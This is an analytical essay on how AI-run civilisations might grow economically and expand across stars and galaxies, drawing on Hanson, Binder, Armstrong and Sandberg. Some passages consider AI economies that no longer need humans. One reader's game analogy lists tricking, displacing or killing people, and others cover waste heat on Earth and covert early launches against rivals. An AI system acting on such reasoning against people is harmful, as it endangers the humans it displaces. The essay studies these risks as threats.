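*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) makes the same point about civilisations spread over several stars. It calls the belief that they would all behave alike the "monocultural fallacy". Colonies too far apart to coordinate can't keep to a single policy, whether to expand or to stay put. They also don't need to be overcrowded to send out ships. The galaxy would fill up quickly by cosmic standards if every colony launched just one ship every 10,000 years, for any reason.

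Scientific American's *Galactic Extremism* warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that any species that survives long enough must expand because it can't contain its growth. The argument from numbers requires only that many groups decide for themselves and that nobody can stop the ones that want to go, so it doesn't depend on that assumption.

There might be fewer independent groups than the acres suggest, because Hanson expects copies of about 1,000 people to earn most of the wages in the em economy. If each set of copies thought alike and had a one in a thousand chance of wanting to leave, there would be a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 sets wanted to. But copies would probably come to disagree over thousands of subjective years, which would raise the number of independent groups.

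Someone might also stop the groups that wanted to leave. Ćirković mentions a suggestion that efficient city-states could contain would-be empire-builders. Long delays would make this difficult once the empire-builders had left, because the city-states would have to act together far from home. A singleton could do it more easily by controlling launches, or by building the same rule into all minds before those minds drifted apart. They wouldn't then need to exchange messages to keep the rule. But the rule would have to be very reliable if, as *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) argues, the fastest expanders would probably win any struggle for the galaxy.

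Without such control, the claim that nobody would expand is very hard to defend. The claim that most of the original population would stay near home is much easier to defend, because a few minds leaving gives the rest no reason to follow. But if the settlers' descendants kept spreading, most AI minds would eventually live around other stars. They would probably still live in small, dense communities, for the same reasons as the minds back home.

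## Whether fast growth hastens or delays leaving home

Cannell's economic argument against starships was that an AI civilisation could multiply far sooner by investing at home. Whether he is right depends on how fast its economy grows, which is not the same as how fast its members think.

### Thinking faster and growing faster

Hanson calls it a myth that ems would speed up economic growth much just by thinking faster than people. He still expects their economy to double every few weeks, mainly because factories could make workers as fast as they make machines. Today, a company that builds a second factory has to find people to staff it. Hanson bases his estimate on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods, and on how sharply growth sped up when people adopted farming and later industry, though two past jumps are limited evidence.

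In his blog post *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson responds to the bolder claim that a million excellent AI researchers, each running at a million times human speed, might make AI progress a hundred billion times faster, so that three centuries of it would take a tenth of a second. He replies that running them would cost at least as much as running a trillion ems at human speed, so the economy would already have to be enormous. He adds that most innovation doesn't come from formal research, and that progress in some fields seems to rise only with the square root of the number of researchers.

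Even with the square root, progress would be about 300,000 times faster, and the three centuries would take about eight hours. The cost of the hardware and the time it takes to build and test things are better objections. Hanson also thought that AI made by ordinary programming was centuries away, and a reader has since commented that the post "has aged badly". The criticism is fair, but his argument about growth doesn't depend on that forecast.

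### How fast automated industry could double

The most detailed estimates come from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder starts from US government tables of what each industry buys from every other. He assumes that robots and computers do all the work, using 2017 production methods, and that the economy reinvests everything it produces in growth. Output would then double roughly once a year.

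His longer study, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, assumes a $30,000 robot that works around the clock. If it earned $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in six weeks. The study also allows for worse ore, a month's delay for new equipment and six months' for new buildings. A later instalment, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, drops the offices and other things that only human workers need, and brings back older methods that used more labour and less machinery, some from 1947.

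| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Plants run at emergency levels, all output reinvested | 1.2 years |
| Plants run every hour of the week, all output reinvested | 9 months |
| Emergency levels, some output consumed | 2.2 years |
| Every hour of the week, some output consumed | 1.2 years |
| Existing or older methods, chosen to suit cheap labour | 4 to 8 months |

Binder finds that even free labour would raise these growth rates only slightly, because the economy would still have to make steel, machinery and buildings. This supports Hanson's view that faster minds alone wouldn't add much to growth.

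Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, expects faster doublings later. Its 2025 paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* begins with a $100,000 robot that earns back its price in under six months, so the number of robots could double within months. The paper then uses living things as a guide to what better technology might do. Duckweed can double its mass in under two days, and one species of bacterium doubles in under ten minutes. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings and describe three stages: AI directing human workers, machines that copy themselves, and manufacturing that places individual atoms.

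One critic of a related essay, *The Industrial Explosion*, called its estimates "systematically too slow". The essay treated the growth rates of living things as a rough upper limit, and the critic saw no reason why engineers couldn't beat evolution. But bacteria double in ten minutes only when they have plenty of food. An industry that starts from rock has to make its own inputs first, so bacterial growth is a poor guide to how fast it could grow.

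Present-day factories are far slower. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with production doubling every six months from almost nothing. Production of robotic arms, a mature business, takes about eight years to double. A new factory takes at best six to nine months to build in China and usually over two years in the West, and the world's supply of precision gears would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. These figures assume that people run the factories, so they are better evidence of how slowly an automated economy might start than of how fast it could grow later.

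Binder also expects a slow start. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* models an autonomous sector that starts small and grows partly on investment from the existing economy. He thinks total production would take several years to double, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In a comment on Part 1, a reader suggested that computer chips would slow growth, because they are complicated to make and new plants take a long time to build. Binder replied, without convincing the reader, that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy would need, so it could make up for the long waits by building more plants at once.

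Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder for a podcast. The person who shared the episode on a forum thought Binder had shown that such growth was possible but had said very little about how likely it was, and that seems right. If machines could do every job, a doubling time of around a year looks well supported, but doubling in a month would require technology that nobody has yet.

Part 3 includes a simple model of why construction delays matter more as growth speeds up. Suppose each unit of capital makes a units of new capital a year, but every new unit takes L years to install. The growth rate g then satisfies:

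g = a × e^(−gL)

If installation takes half a year and capital produces its own value once a year, the economy doubles about every 12 months. Capital ten times as productive would cut that to three months. Doubling every month would require capital that produced its own value every 16 hours, or much quicker installation.

### When a distant project is worth the delay

The same arithmetic applies to a ship. If an economy doubles in time D, a unit invested there becomes 2^(t/D) units after time t. A project that takes time T and pays back R times its cost is therefore better than staying at home only if:

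R > 2^(T/D)

Speed-up does not appear in this formula. *The Theory of Interstellar Trade* (Krugman, 2010), written in 1978 as a serious analysis of a silly subject, explains why. A merchant on a ship travelling close to the speed of light experiences a shorter trip than the people at home, but Krugman says the clock at home should set the interest. The merchant could have bought a bond there instead, and its value when the ship returns doesn't depend on how much time passed on board. Likewise, factories at home will have doubled the same number of times whether the investor experienced eight years or eight million.

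| Destination | Delay | Return needed if industry doubles yearly | Return needed if it doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 3 days | 1.006 times | 1.07 times |
| Mars | 7 months | 1.5 times | 128 times |
| Nearest star, at half the speed of light | 8.5 years | about 360 times | about 5×10³⁰ times |

*Researcher Returns Diminish* puts the world economy's present doubling time at roughly 15 years. At that rate, the trip to the nearest star would need to return only about one and a half times its cost. Fast growth therefore makes distant places less attractive, especially the farthest ones. An economy that doubled every month would have a strong reason to use the resources on Earth and the Moon before expanding to Mars.

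A self-replicating probe doesn't avoid this problem. Suppose one copy of a seed factory goes to the star while an identical copy stays at home, and each doubles in size every year once it starts building. By the time the probe lands, the copy at home is 360 times bigger, and it keeps that lead as long as it has room to grow.

### How soon the room runs out

It would not have room for long. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, work out how soon growing energy use would reach various physical limits. For the Sun's whole output, the time is:

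t = ln(L / P) / r

L is the Sun's output, P is present power use and r is the yearly growth rate. The logarithm comes to 30.6, or 44 doublings. Nachtrieb and Smith warn that AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3% to 15% a year. If total energy use followed, the time would fall from about 1,000 years to about 200. An economy that doubled every year would take 44 years, and one that doubled every month would take three years and eight months.

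The starting point hardly matters. Beginning with ten times as much power would save only about three doublings.

This lowers the return that a ship to the star must earn. The figure of 5×10³⁰ assumes that industry at home doubles 102 times during the journey, but the Sun's energy allows only about 44 doublings. A unit invested at home today could therefore grow at most about 2×10¹³ times, and the maximum for later investments halves with each doubling. A ship launched during the last few doublings would need to return only a few times what was invested in it. If industry doubled every month, a ship launched at the start would have more than half its journey left when industry reached the Sun's energy limit.

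After that, more efficient computers could keep useful output growing for a while, but a civilisation that wanted more energy from starlight would have to go to other stars. The next doubling would need a second star like the Sun, and the nearest is over four light years away.

Nachtrieb and Smith also calculate when growth among the stars would hit the speed of light. If stars are evenly spread, the energy within reach rises with the cube of the distance X that the civilisation has settled. To keep growing at rate r, its frontier has to move outwards at speed rX/3, so it reaches the speed of light, c, when:

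X = 3c / r

An economy growing 1% a year would have to slow its growth once it had expanded 300 light years. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018) makes a similar calculation for growth of about 2% and puts the date between 2900 and 3400. An economy that doubles every year would have to slow at 4.3 light years, roughly when it reached the nearest star. One that doubles every month would have to slow at about a third of a light year, before it reached any other star.

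From then on, total resources can grow no faster than the cube of time. A civilisation that had been spreading at a steady speed for 100 years could grow by at most 3% a year, and after 1,000 years by at most 0.3%. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), growth can be explosive when an economy can use its output to make more of every input it needs, and it slows when one input can no longer keep up. Automation would remove that limit for labour, but the speed of light would still limit how quickly the civilisation could reach new sources of energy.

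Growth must eventually slow under any plan. Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years* quotes Hanson's estimate that another million years of the last century's growth would multiply the economy by 10³⁰⁰⁰. That estimate is too low, since it implies growth of only 0.7% a year, which is below the last century's rate.

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* describes an argument by McInnes, who called this barrier the "light cage" and thought a civilisation that hit it would either collapse or agree to stop growing. But a civilisation could keep expanding after its exponential growth ended, if growth levelled off in the places it had filled while its frontier kept moving. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* mentions a model of this kind in which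 settlers fill the galaxy in a few million years.

The doubling time at home would matter little once ships were travelling between galaxies. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) points out that such travel takes vastly longer than building the next generation of ships. Fast growth would bring the departure forward by decades or centuries but would barely change when the ships reached another galaxy.

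### Patient and impatient agents

A civilisation could fill its home system without wanting to leave it. An agent that discounts the future values a payoff less the longer it has to wait. If its discount rate is ρ per clock year, it gains by investing at home as long as industry there grows faster than ρ. Monthly doubling is a growth rate of about 8.3 a year, so an agent with a ρ of 5 would still build factories as fast as it could, even though a year's wait would cut a payoff's value to it by more than 99%.

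Once this agent was using all the Sun's energy, it would have little interest in other stars. At a rate of 500% a year, compounded continuously, an 8.5-year trip would have to return e^(5 × 8.5), or about 3×10¹⁸, times the energy spent on it to be worth the wait. Getting a 10-kilogram probe up to speed takes about 1.4×10¹⁷ joules. A star like the Sun gives off about 9×10¹⁶ times that in a year, so even a whole year of its output, available on arrival, would not be enough. The agent would therefore build a Dyson swarm and expand no further. At 5% a year, a rate closer to human ones, the trip would need to return only about one and a half times the energy spent on it.

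The answer depends partly on whether the agent discounts by clock time or by subjective time. At a million-fold speed-up, a mind that discounted by 1% per subjective year wouldn't build a factory that paid for itself in a month, so it would have no part in the boom. The minds that ran such an economy would have to be extremely patient by human standards, but they might still not be patient enough to wait eight years for a star.

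Impatience also slows growth at home. Part 1 uses a standard economic model of saving, in which the best growth rate is (r − ρ)/η. The economy's fastest possible growth rate is r, ρ measures impatience, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If r is 0.59, ρ is 0.1 and η is 1.5, the doubling time rises from 14 months to about 25.

An agent that cares only about what share of the reachable universe it ends up with, not when it gets it, also has reason to grow at home first, because a bigger industry can launch more ships and perhaps faster ones. If Greenblatt's estimates are about right, an agent that waited 44 years would lose only roughly a hundred-millionth of what it could have had.

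A patient agent wouldn't need to keep every ship at home until then. That 10-kilogram probe would take as much energy as humanity uses in about two hours, and after ten doublings the economy would use that much in seven seconds. The agent might well send a few probes early, just in case, though most of its industry would still be better employed at home.

### The danger while industry is still local

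The two agents want very different things from space, but both begin by building as much as they can near Earth, where people live. One of Binder's readers asked who would buy the output of an economy that doubled every month. Another replied by comparing it to a video game in which the player builds automated factories on an alien planet. The player doesn't need the "native critters" as customers. If the critters occupy something useful, the player can trade with them, trick them, push them out or kill them, and the economy grows in every case.

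People would be useful at first. Binder calculates that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before needing more workers. That is only a little over four doublings, and he expects AI to have taken over the remaining tasks by then. He compares the result to oil states, whose rulers can ignore their citizens because they don't need tax revenue from them. People could lose their bargaining power in this way even if every AI obeyed its owner.

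Earth would still be valuable for some time after that. Mines would need more land, for instance. Part 1 estimates that in an economy ten times the size of today's, miners would be digging ore that is about 0.15% copper, compared with 0.5% now, so they would have to shift over three times as much rock for each tonne of metal. Sunlight would matter even more. After ten doublings, the sunlight reaching Earth would supply more than eight times the power the whole economy used. If an industry that doubled yearly could capture all of it at once, it would gain about three years of growth. The gain would fall to about four days after 20 doublings and about six minutes after 30. These are upper limits, because the industry would have to build the collectors first.

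People would therefore be most exposed between roughly the fifth doubling, when the economy no longer needed their work, and the twentieth, when Earth had become a small part of the resources it could use. Waste heat from industry would also become dangerous during this period if the factories stayed on Earth. The period would last about 15 years if industry doubled yearly and 15 months if it doubled monthly. Slower growth would leave people in danger for longer but also give them more time to agree on limits and enforce them.

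Hanson is fairly optimistic about this stage and expects humans to live comfortably on the margins of em society. But he says that slow minds, whether human or retired em, can expect to last only as long as the fast civilisation around them stays stable. A person who hoped to live another 40 years would need their property rights to survive the whole rush to use the Sun's energy, and a fast civilisation could rewrite its laws many times in the time that person took to read one draft.

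## How fast expansion could go and what rivals do to the pace

A civilisation that had run out of room around its first star could keep growing only by spreading to others. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated that six hours of the Sun's energy output would be enough to send self-replicating probes to every galaxy that a ship could reach at 80% of the speed of light.

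They call their method exploratory engineering, which means looking for designs that known physics allows and that engineers could plausibly build one day. They assume that people will learn to copy anything nature does, including self-replication and intelligence, and that machines can take over any task a person can perform. A civilisation of AI minds with its own industry would already have achieved most of this.

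### From Mercury to other galaxies

The energy comes from a Dyson swarm, which Armstrong and Sandberg would build from Mercury because the planet is close to the Sun and mostly metal. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, would provide 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equal to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. That is more than enough for thin mirrors that focus sunlight onto engines.

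Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario for dismantling Mercury starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. They assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power, a tenth of this power goes into throwing material off the planet, and the material takes five years to become working collectors. Sunlight at Mercury's distance is about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first panels supply 3 gigawatts. In five years, a tenth of that power can lift the material for nearly 700 square kilometres of new collectors, whose power lifts still more. They calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

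The swarm then powers coilguns, which are long rows of electromagnets, or lasers that push the probes up to speed, so the probes don't have to carry fuel for the launch. Each one delivers a replicator that weighs 30 grams, including its AI and its tools. Such a light replicator is plausible because an acorn weighs about a gram and grows into a large tree that uses sunlight to make more acorns. The replicator could also carry enough memory, since a gram of diamond that used two kinds of carbon atom as bits could hold about twenty times one estimate of all the data in the world.

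Nearly all the rest of the probe's mass is fuel for slowing down when it arrives. The mass grows exponentially:

M / m = e^(artanh(v/c) × c/u)

M is the probe's mass at launch, m is the payload, v is the speed it has to lose and u is the effective speed of the rocket's exhaust. For a fusion rocket, u is about 8.4% of the speed of light. Slowing down from 80% of the speed of light then takes about 450,000 times the mass of the payload, or 13.6 tonnes for 30 grams. Slowing down from 99% would take more than a billion tonnes, so Armstrong and Sandberg match each kind of rocket with a speed it can manage:

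| How the probe brakes | Mass at launch | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Probes sent to each | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| No rocket | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

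The probes without rockets rely on the expansion of space to slow them down, which works best for the most distant galaxies.

The six-hour estimate for launching the probes follows from their energy needs and the power available. Each of the 1.52 billion fusion probes needs 9×10²⁰ joules, for a total of 1.37×10³⁰ joules. If collectors turn a third of the Sun's 3.8×10²⁶ watts into power and launchers pass on half of that, the probes receive 6.3×10²⁵ watts. Supplying the total energy at that rate takes 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

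When a probe reaches a new galaxy, it builds another swarm and sends smaller, slower probes to the stars there. Armstrong and Sandberg think two or three generations of replicators could reach nearly every star. The six hours refers only to the small amount of energy needed for launch, and the flights between galaxies would still take millions or billions of years.

### The assumptions that matter most

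In a later talk, *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, Armstrong (2018) says the main assumption is that mines and factories on Mercury can produce the collectors that power more mines and factories. Even an inefficient loop of this kind grows exponentially, so the details hardly matter. Without such a loop, nobody will take Mercury apart in any reasonable time.

The payload also matters a great deal. The heaviest replicator Armstrong and Sandberg consider, a very cautious design from 1980, weighs 500 tonnes, and launching it with fusion rockets would take 11,400 years of the Sun's output. Poor engines would also slow the launch. Halving the exhaust speed squares the ratio of launch mass to payload, so a fusion probe with a 30-gram payload would weigh about 6 million tonnes and the launch would take some 280 years. In Muehlhauser's interview *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*,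 Sandberg says that a 500-tonne payload and a fusion reactor 45% less efficient would stretch the launch to a billion years. He advises critics to focus on this part of the argument, though he thinks magnetic sails, which brake by pushing against the thin gas in space, might avoid the problem.

The antimatter figure assumes that making antimatter wastes no energy. Even if the process wasted 99.9% of its energy, the launch would take only about two weeks.

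Dust is the other weak point. At these speeds, hitting a grain of a billionth of a gram releases as much energy as a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg suppose that a probe can survive this but nothing bigger, and that it can fold itself up to a cross-section of one square centimetre. The number of probes needed for one to get through is then:

R = e^(dAρ)

Here d is the distance, A is the cross-section and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit volume. For the farthest galaxies, the exponent is about 3.4, so 31 probes would be enough, which they round up to 40. With ten times as much dust, the exponent would be 34 and each of those galaxies would need about 700 trillion probes.

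Armstrong and Sandberg seem too pessimistic when they write that so much dust would make it hard to get beyond the Local Group, the few dozen galaxies nearest to ours. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that on their original figures a single probe could expect to travel nearly 4 billion light years, and that probes could cross the local supercluster, which is much larger than the Local Group, even if the dust were 36 times denser. Dust is a far worse problem inside the Milky Way, so the main launch might have to start from a staging post outside the galaxy, which would add about ten thousand years.

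The six hours could therefore easily become centuries or millennia, but that would make little difference to a civilisation planning flights of a billion years. Only a combination of heavy payloads and bad engines, or much more dust than astronomers expect, would put distant galaxies out of reach for a civilisation with one star.

### What a year of delay loses

The reachable universe is shrinking, which seems like a good reason to expand quickly. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates its radius at 16.5 billion light years for anything that leaves now at the speed of light. That radius shrinks by about one light year every year, putting about three more galaxies permanently out of reach each year.

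In an earlier book, Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, considers whether this calls for "a grand strategy of haste" and concludes that it doesn't. What matters is the share of the whole that goes each year, which he gives as about one part in five billion. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share is three times the loss in radius:

3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 = 1 / 5,500,000,000

His figure is right to the nearest billion or so. It relies on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. If that model is wrong, the limits could be quite different.

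| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 part in 66 billion |
| 1 year | 1 part in 5.5 billion |
| 1,000 years | 1 part in 5.5 million |
| 1 million years | 1 part in 5,500 |

Starlight also goes unused while a civilisation waits to expand. The Sun has about five billion years left as an ordinary star, so a civilisation that could use only starlight would lose roughly a five-billionth of the remaining light from each star like it for every year it waited. It would lose far less if it could use the energy in a star's mass.

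Travelling faster makes much more difference than leaving earlier. Going from 80% to 99% of the speed of light multiplies the number of galaxies within reach by more than five. Even an extra 0.1% of speed would add at least 0.3% to the reachable volume, about 16 times what would be lost by waiting a million years. Armstrong has therefore advised settlers to take their time over research and then travel as fast as they can.

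Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, turns this into a rule for a single trip. If a ship could leave now at speed v₁, or after a delay d at a higher speed v₂, the later ship arrives first when:

L / v₁ > d + L / v₂

If more research would raise a ship's speed from 50% to 60% of the speed of light, the faster ship would save only 1.4 years on a trip to the nearest star, so it isn't worth waiting longer than that. It would save more than 800,000 years on a trip to the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, and over 300 million years on a trip to a galaxy a billion light years away, ignoring the expansion of space. A civilisation might therefore settle a few nearby stars early and put off the long voyages.

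An AI civilisation might not want to travel fast to nearby stars. By the rocket equation, a fission probe that had to brake from only 10% of the speed of light would weigh less than 400 grams, compared with 35 tonnes for a faster one, and launching it would take about three million times less energy. At that speed, it could still cross the Milky Way in a million years. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that a leisurely pace might be "totally acceptable" for local settlement if there were no competitors.

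A million-fold speed-up doesn't change any of these shares. A patient civilisation should accept a year's delay if the delay raised the whole project's chance of success by more than one part in 5.5 billion, and a year spent checking the probes' designs would very likely do that.

### Racing for the same galaxies

The calculation changes when two groups want the same places. In *Space races*, Sandberg imagines groups that start from the same place and can convert matter into energy perfectly. A group with resources of mass R makes a fraction f of them into probes and uses the rest to launch them. The kinetic energy of the probes is (γ − 1) times the energy locked up in their mass, where γ is the factor from relativity that rises without limit as speed approaches that of light. Setting this equal to the energy available gives:

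(γ − 1) f = 1 − f, so γ = 1/f and v = c√(1 − f²)

A group that puts half its resources into probes can launch them at 87% of the speed of light. A rival with twice the resources could build the same number of probes with a quarter of its resources and launch them at 97%. Its probes would reach Andromeda about 300,000 years earlier. If both groups can see what the other is doing, the richer one wins everywhere.

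The poorer group could send fewer, faster probes to a handful of good targets. This works only if it keeps the plan secret, because if the richer group noticed, it could do the same and still be faster.

Extra resources also stop helping at some point, because dust and radiation limit how fast a probe can safely travel. Once both groups can reach that speed, winning depends on luck and on who left first. Sandberg assumes that nobody can gain by seizing what another group has already claimed, because the owner could destroy it rather than hand it over. On that assumption, a group that leaves one day before an equally fast rival reaches every galaxy first and keeps them all. Without a rival, leaving a day earlier would gain the group about one part in two trillion.

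The waiting rule still applies when groups compete, because better ships will overtake a group that leaves with poor engines. Sandberg expects sensible competitors to wait until their technology has stopped improving, but then the richer group wins, so the poorer one has a reason to leave early in secret. A rich group that suspects this can't safely wait either. The pressure to leave early would be greatest when engines were nearly as good as they could get, and when the groups were evenly matched or couldn't watch one another.

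#### Gathering resources on the way

A weaker group can also win by using nearby resources first. In Sandberg's example, the target is 200 light years away. The stronger group has 80% of a solar system's resources and sets off at once at 83% of the speed of light, so it arrives in about 240 years. If the weaker group also left at once, it could reach only 55% of the speed of light and would take about 360 years. Instead, it spreads to nearby stars, takes control of their resources and then launches much faster probes, which arrive in 214 years.

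Light would take 200 years, so the weaker group can spend only a short time gathering. By Sandberg's formula, it should ideally gather for about 12 years. If it spends less than 7 years, it doesn't gather enough to overtake its rival, and if it spends more than 40, it leaves too late.

The example assumes that the group can use a star's resources as soon as it arrives. Sandberg notes that he and Armstrong had estimated that developing a new system would take about 40 years, which would wipe out the advantage. Over 2 million light years, however, 40 years would hardly matter and the strategy would work well. He also calls the stronger group's plan a major mistake, because it could have gathered nearby resources too and would then have won.

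Competition can therefore speed up expansion near home even when it delays long voyages. This is bad for a slow society, because the nearest resources are in its own solar system. Earth has only three millionths of the Sun's mass, but if a civilisation racing its rivals and launching probes at 87% of the speed of light could turn Earth into energy as well, its probes would reach Andromeda nearly three years sooner. Such a civilisation might care only about arriving earlier, even by three years on a journey of three million, though one without rivals would have no reason to care about so small a gain.

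### Would a race burn everything up?

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models a much more destructive race, in which a wave of colonists travels between "oases" such as stars. Each colony grows for a while and then launches seeds towards new oases, though many seeds die on the way. Nobody owns an empty oasis until somebody lands there. In the model, the wave has spread for so long that selection determines which colonists are at the front, whatever the first colonists wanted.

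Suppose each colony at the front launches a thousand seeds and ten survive. Some colonists could pull ahead of the rest by leaving home sooner or by building faster seeds that take more resources. Fewer of their seeds would survive, but their numbers could still grow, and they would become the new front. This would continue until each colony used everything it gathered to produce, on average, one seed that survived to settle another oasis.

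Hanson finds that these colonists would give up enormous resources for tougher seeds. If the risk per light year is constant, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth as much as a million that can travel twice as far for the same risk. Even colonists who fell behind would mostly try to catch up rather than build anything to last. He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

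Sandberg reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He calculates that the radius of the region a civilisation must harvest grows only with the cube root of the γ it wants to reach. Raising γ from 2 to 100 million, far beyond what an ordinary probe could survive, would require a region only 464 times as wide. One solar system is enough for a γ of 2, so even a γ of 100 million would use up about 100 million solar systems, or one in 2,500 of the Milky Way's stars. He concludes that the race for speed would consume very little of what the winners could reach.

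The two models differ mainly in how many generations they allow:

| | Hanson | Armstrong and Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Repeated stops to grow and launch again | Straight to each galaxy, then to each star |
| Generations | Many | Two or three |
| Space | No outer limit | The reachable universe |
| What decides behaviour | Selection at the front | The plans of those who launch |

Selection has little chance to change what the colonists want in only two or three generations. Armstrong and Sandberg think having so few generations also makes it easier for the senders to keep control. They say that Hanson's model relies on short jumps. This is slightly unfair, because his colonists choose how far to fly and pass many oases on the way. But his result does need many generations, so each jump must be short compared with the whole journey.

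Sandberg's later work reintroduces some stops. Probes lose speed as space expands, so stopping to relaunch helps them go further. At 50% of the speed of light, one extra stop every billion years would extend their reach by 86%, putting more than six times as many galaxies within range. But stops that far apart leave time for only a few generations of probes.

Software minds could also resist selection better than animals can. They can compare several copies of their instructions and correct the errors, and a list of long-term aims would add almost nothing to a probe's mass. A patient civilisation could therefore put off its other aims until no unclaimed galaxies were left. This would take a lot of self-control, which engineers can build into a probe more easily than into a population of settlers.

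Sandberg's model seems to fit the first large launch from a single solar system better. Hanson's fits better if many independent groups spread from star to star without a plan, as Schmidhuber's competing AIs might. In his later paper on the frontier, Hanson says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era, so he doesn't treat this unplanned spread as inevitable.

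Racers could waste a lot of resources even in Sandberg's model. Once their probes can't go any faster, each group may send extra ones, which he calls "lottery tickets", in the hope that a rival's probe hits dust and theirs doesn't. There is no natural limit to how many it might send. At the start, though, a group can use only what it already holds, so a race that begins in our solar system can use up at most that system and whatever the racers seize nearby, which is a negligible part of the universe but includes everywhere people live.

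### A singleton's timetable

Most of this pressure to launch early would disappear for a singleton, a civilisation with a single decision-maker at the top. It would have no equal at home to beat, so it wouldn't need to send long-shot probes. If it were patient enough to want other galaxies, its best plan would be to improve its engines until further research was no longer worth the delay, gather enough energy nearby, and then launch well-tested probes at close to the highest safe speed.

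A singleton would still risk creating its own rivals. If every ship has the same top speed, nobody can catch one that left earlier. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a group could therefore escape its rulers permanently by heading for the edge of the reachable universe. The surest way to prevent this would be to get there first. They suggest that a dominant group might fill most of the universe with "police probes", which would stay inactive except to stop anyone else from building there, even if the group had no other use for the galaxies. A singleton could delay this if it firmly controlled every launcher, but if it doubted its control, it might expand almost as fast as a civilisation racing against rivals.

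Other civilisations might be expanding elsewhere, but they are a weaker reason to rush than an equal rival at home, which could take everything. If two distant civilisations both spread at nearly the speed of light, a century's delay by one would move their meeting point only about 50 light years closer to it, so it would lose a thin shell of territory.

The singleton's most urgent task would be settling the rules before anyone left. Sandberg warns that bad rules, or none, could lead to enormous waste after the colonies lose contact. A singleton that spent 1,000 years getting the rules right would lose about one part in 5.5 million of what it could have reached.

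## What it would cost to leave a slow society in place

One rule to settle before any ships left would be what happens to the people on Earth. Greenblatt guessed that AIs would lose less than a billionth of what they could eventually have by keeping Earth intact, mostly because building more carefully would slow them down. Heat is the most urgent reason for them to take that care.

### Waste heat

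Earth absorbs about 1.2×10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space. This keeps its effective temperature, the temperature it would seem to have from a distance, at about 255 kelvin, or −18°C. Greenhouse gases make the surface warmer than that. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so if S is the sunlight Earth absorbs and industry on the ground adds heat H, the effective temperature becomes:

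T = 255 × (1 + H/S)^(1/4)

| Doublings of today's power use | Heat from industry | Share of absorbed sunlight | Rise in effective temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.3×10¹⁵ W | 1% | 0.7°C |
| 8 | 5.1×10¹⁵ W | 4% | 2.7°C |
| 10 | 2.0×10¹⁶ W | 17% | 10°C |
| 12 | 8.2×10¹⁶ W | 68% | 35°C |
| 12.6 | 1.2×10¹⁷ W | 100% | 48°C |

If industry doubled every month, it would take just under 13 months to release heat as fast as Earth absorbs it from the Sun. If it doubled every year, it would take just under 13 years. The surface would probably warm by more than the table shows, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas.

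Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, since most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the ground anyway, but they would run out of room. Panels that covered all of Earth's land and turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would supply roughly 5×10¹⁵ watts, enough for only eight doublings, and would leave no land for farms. Growth much beyond that point has to happen somewhere else if people are to keep the planet.

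Suppose an AI civilisation limited its industry on Earth to 1% of the absorbed sunlight, about 60 times humanity's present power use. If it spent a tenth of that power on launches and its launchers wasted nothing, it could send 60 billion tonnes a year into space. How long the limit delayed it would depend on how much it had already built there. If a share f of its industry was in space when growth on the ground stopped, and that part got no more help from Earth, it would need this many doublings to catch up:

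log₂(1/f)

Sparing Earth would set the civilisation back a little over three doublings if a tenth of its industry were already in space, and ten if only a thousandth were. Moving industry into space early would therefore make the delay much shorter, and supplies from the ground would shorten it further.

### A gap in the swarm

Earth also needs sunlight, so a Dyson swarm would have to let some through. Earth receives so little of the Sun's output that an economy doubling every year could make up for the loss with a fiftieth of a second of growth.

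The gap would have to be bigger than that share suggests, because light reaches Earth from the Sun's whole disc. At Mercury's distance, the gap would take up about one part in 73,000 of the swarm. Collectors further out could catch the light that went through the gap and missed Earth. Collectors whose orbits crossed the gap could turn edge-on as they passed through it.

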